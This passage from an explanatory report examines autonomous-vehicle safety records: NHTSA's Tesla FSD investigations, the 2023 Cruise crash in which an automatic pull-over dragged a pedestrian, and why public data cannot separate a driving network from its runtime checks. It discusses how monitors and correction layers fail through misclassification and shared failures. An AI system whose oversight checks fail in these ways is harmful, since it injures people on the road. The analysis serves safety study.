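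The case provides even less information about how Tesla trained the system. The investigation covers versions labelled both "Beta" and "Supervised", so it may mix incidents from before and after Tesla's switch to a single network in 2024. Without the software version for each incident, no one can tell from the totals whether the switch made violations more or less common.

NHTSA has not published a finding about the cause. Its investigation is a *preliminary evaluation*, the first step in a process that can lead to a deeper engineering analysis and eventually a recall. Electrek reported that the evaluation was still open in March 2026, and that NHTSA had just moved a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to the next stage. According to NHTSA, the visibility investigation involves nine crashes, one of them fatal.

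The visibility case concerns runtime monitoring as well as driving. Transport Topics reports that regulators worry FSD does not detect when its cameras' view is impaired and so fails to warn the driver. If so, the same conditions that cause the network to fail also keep the driver from being alerted to correct it. Both layers would then be weakest at the same time, which is the kind of shared failure Littlewood and Rushby describe.

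Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, and that the agency puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA is still deciding whether to investigate and has made no finding on the allegation.

### Cruise: a safety response that dragged a pedestrian

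The Cruise crash is the clearest public example of an automatic safety response doing harm. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour.

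Cruise explained the second movement in its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA. Its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned from the consulting firm Exponent found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

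Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions. California law requires drivers to stop where they won't impede traffic after an accident that damages only property, but to stop immediately at the scene if someone is injured. The right response therefore depends on whether the crash has hurt anyone, and Cruise's software lacked the information to judge that. Staying still would have been safer here, but a car that stayed still after every minor collision would block traffic and might cause further collisions.

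In this case, the record does show that the pull-over came from software meant to make the car safe after a crash, not from an ordinary decision by the driving planner. That software was not strictly a corrector, because it did not overrule a command that broke a rule. But it shares a corrector's basic weakness, which is that its automatic response depends on correctly classifying the situation. The monitor on Flight 903 failed in much the same way.

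Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that its cars would stay stopped after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's motor-vehicle department believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing would probably not reveal such a rare fault. A developer would have to anticipate the situation and stage it, which is difficult when it begins with another driver knocking a person into the car's path.

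### Why the records cannot separate the layers

Even a small number of recalls and investigations can show that a type of failure is possible. Waymo's cars broke a simple rule even though the company trains them to comply and checks their trajectories, so combining training with checks does not guarantee obedience. The Cruise crash shows that a safety response can injure someone.

These records make it hard to compare how often cars break different rules, because a violation is recorded only if it is observed. The school bus in the January incident carried cameras made to film passing cars. A car that follows others too closely leaves no comparable record unless it crashes. The large number of recorded school-bus violations may therefore be due as much to good cameras as to the rule being unusually hard to follow.

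Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Waymo listed 12 citations for 3,067 cars, or one for every 256, while NHTSA listed 58 incidents for 2.9 million Teslas, or one for every 50,000. This nearly 200-fold difference doesn't show how much more often Waymo's system breaks rules. Waymo's cars are taxis that drive themselves throughout the day, while many Teslas may hardly use FSD, and their drivers prevent an unknown number of violations. Waymo's citations also cover only one rule over two months, whereas the reports about Teslas cover several rules over a longer period.

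The companies' safety statistics don't fill the gap either. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla had promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics", and that this exposed gaps in the regulator's own data collection. The letter is political and relies on a Reuters investigation, but its point about missing data is fair. Even a perfectly measured crash rate would describe the car as a whole, so it couldn't isolate the effect of training on traffic rules or of correction while driving.

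To separate the layers, a developer would have to publish the three quantities in the earlier formula. For school buses, they would look like this:

| Quantity | What the developer would count | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| B, violations the network proposes | Plans to drive past a bus with its signals on | Nothing |
| m, share that the check misses | Such plans that the validation layer accepts or fails to stop | Only some of the resulting violations |
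| H, violations that the check causes | Lawful plans that a correction makes unlawful | Isolated cases |

No developer appears to publish how often its onboard software overrides the driving network, or why. The nearest equivalent is the disengagement reports that California collected for years from companies testing cars with a safety driver. These reports list when the driver took over or the system gave up control, usually with a short explanation. A validation layer could reject a thousand trajectories on a drive without causing a disengagement, so the reports don't show how often such rejections happen.
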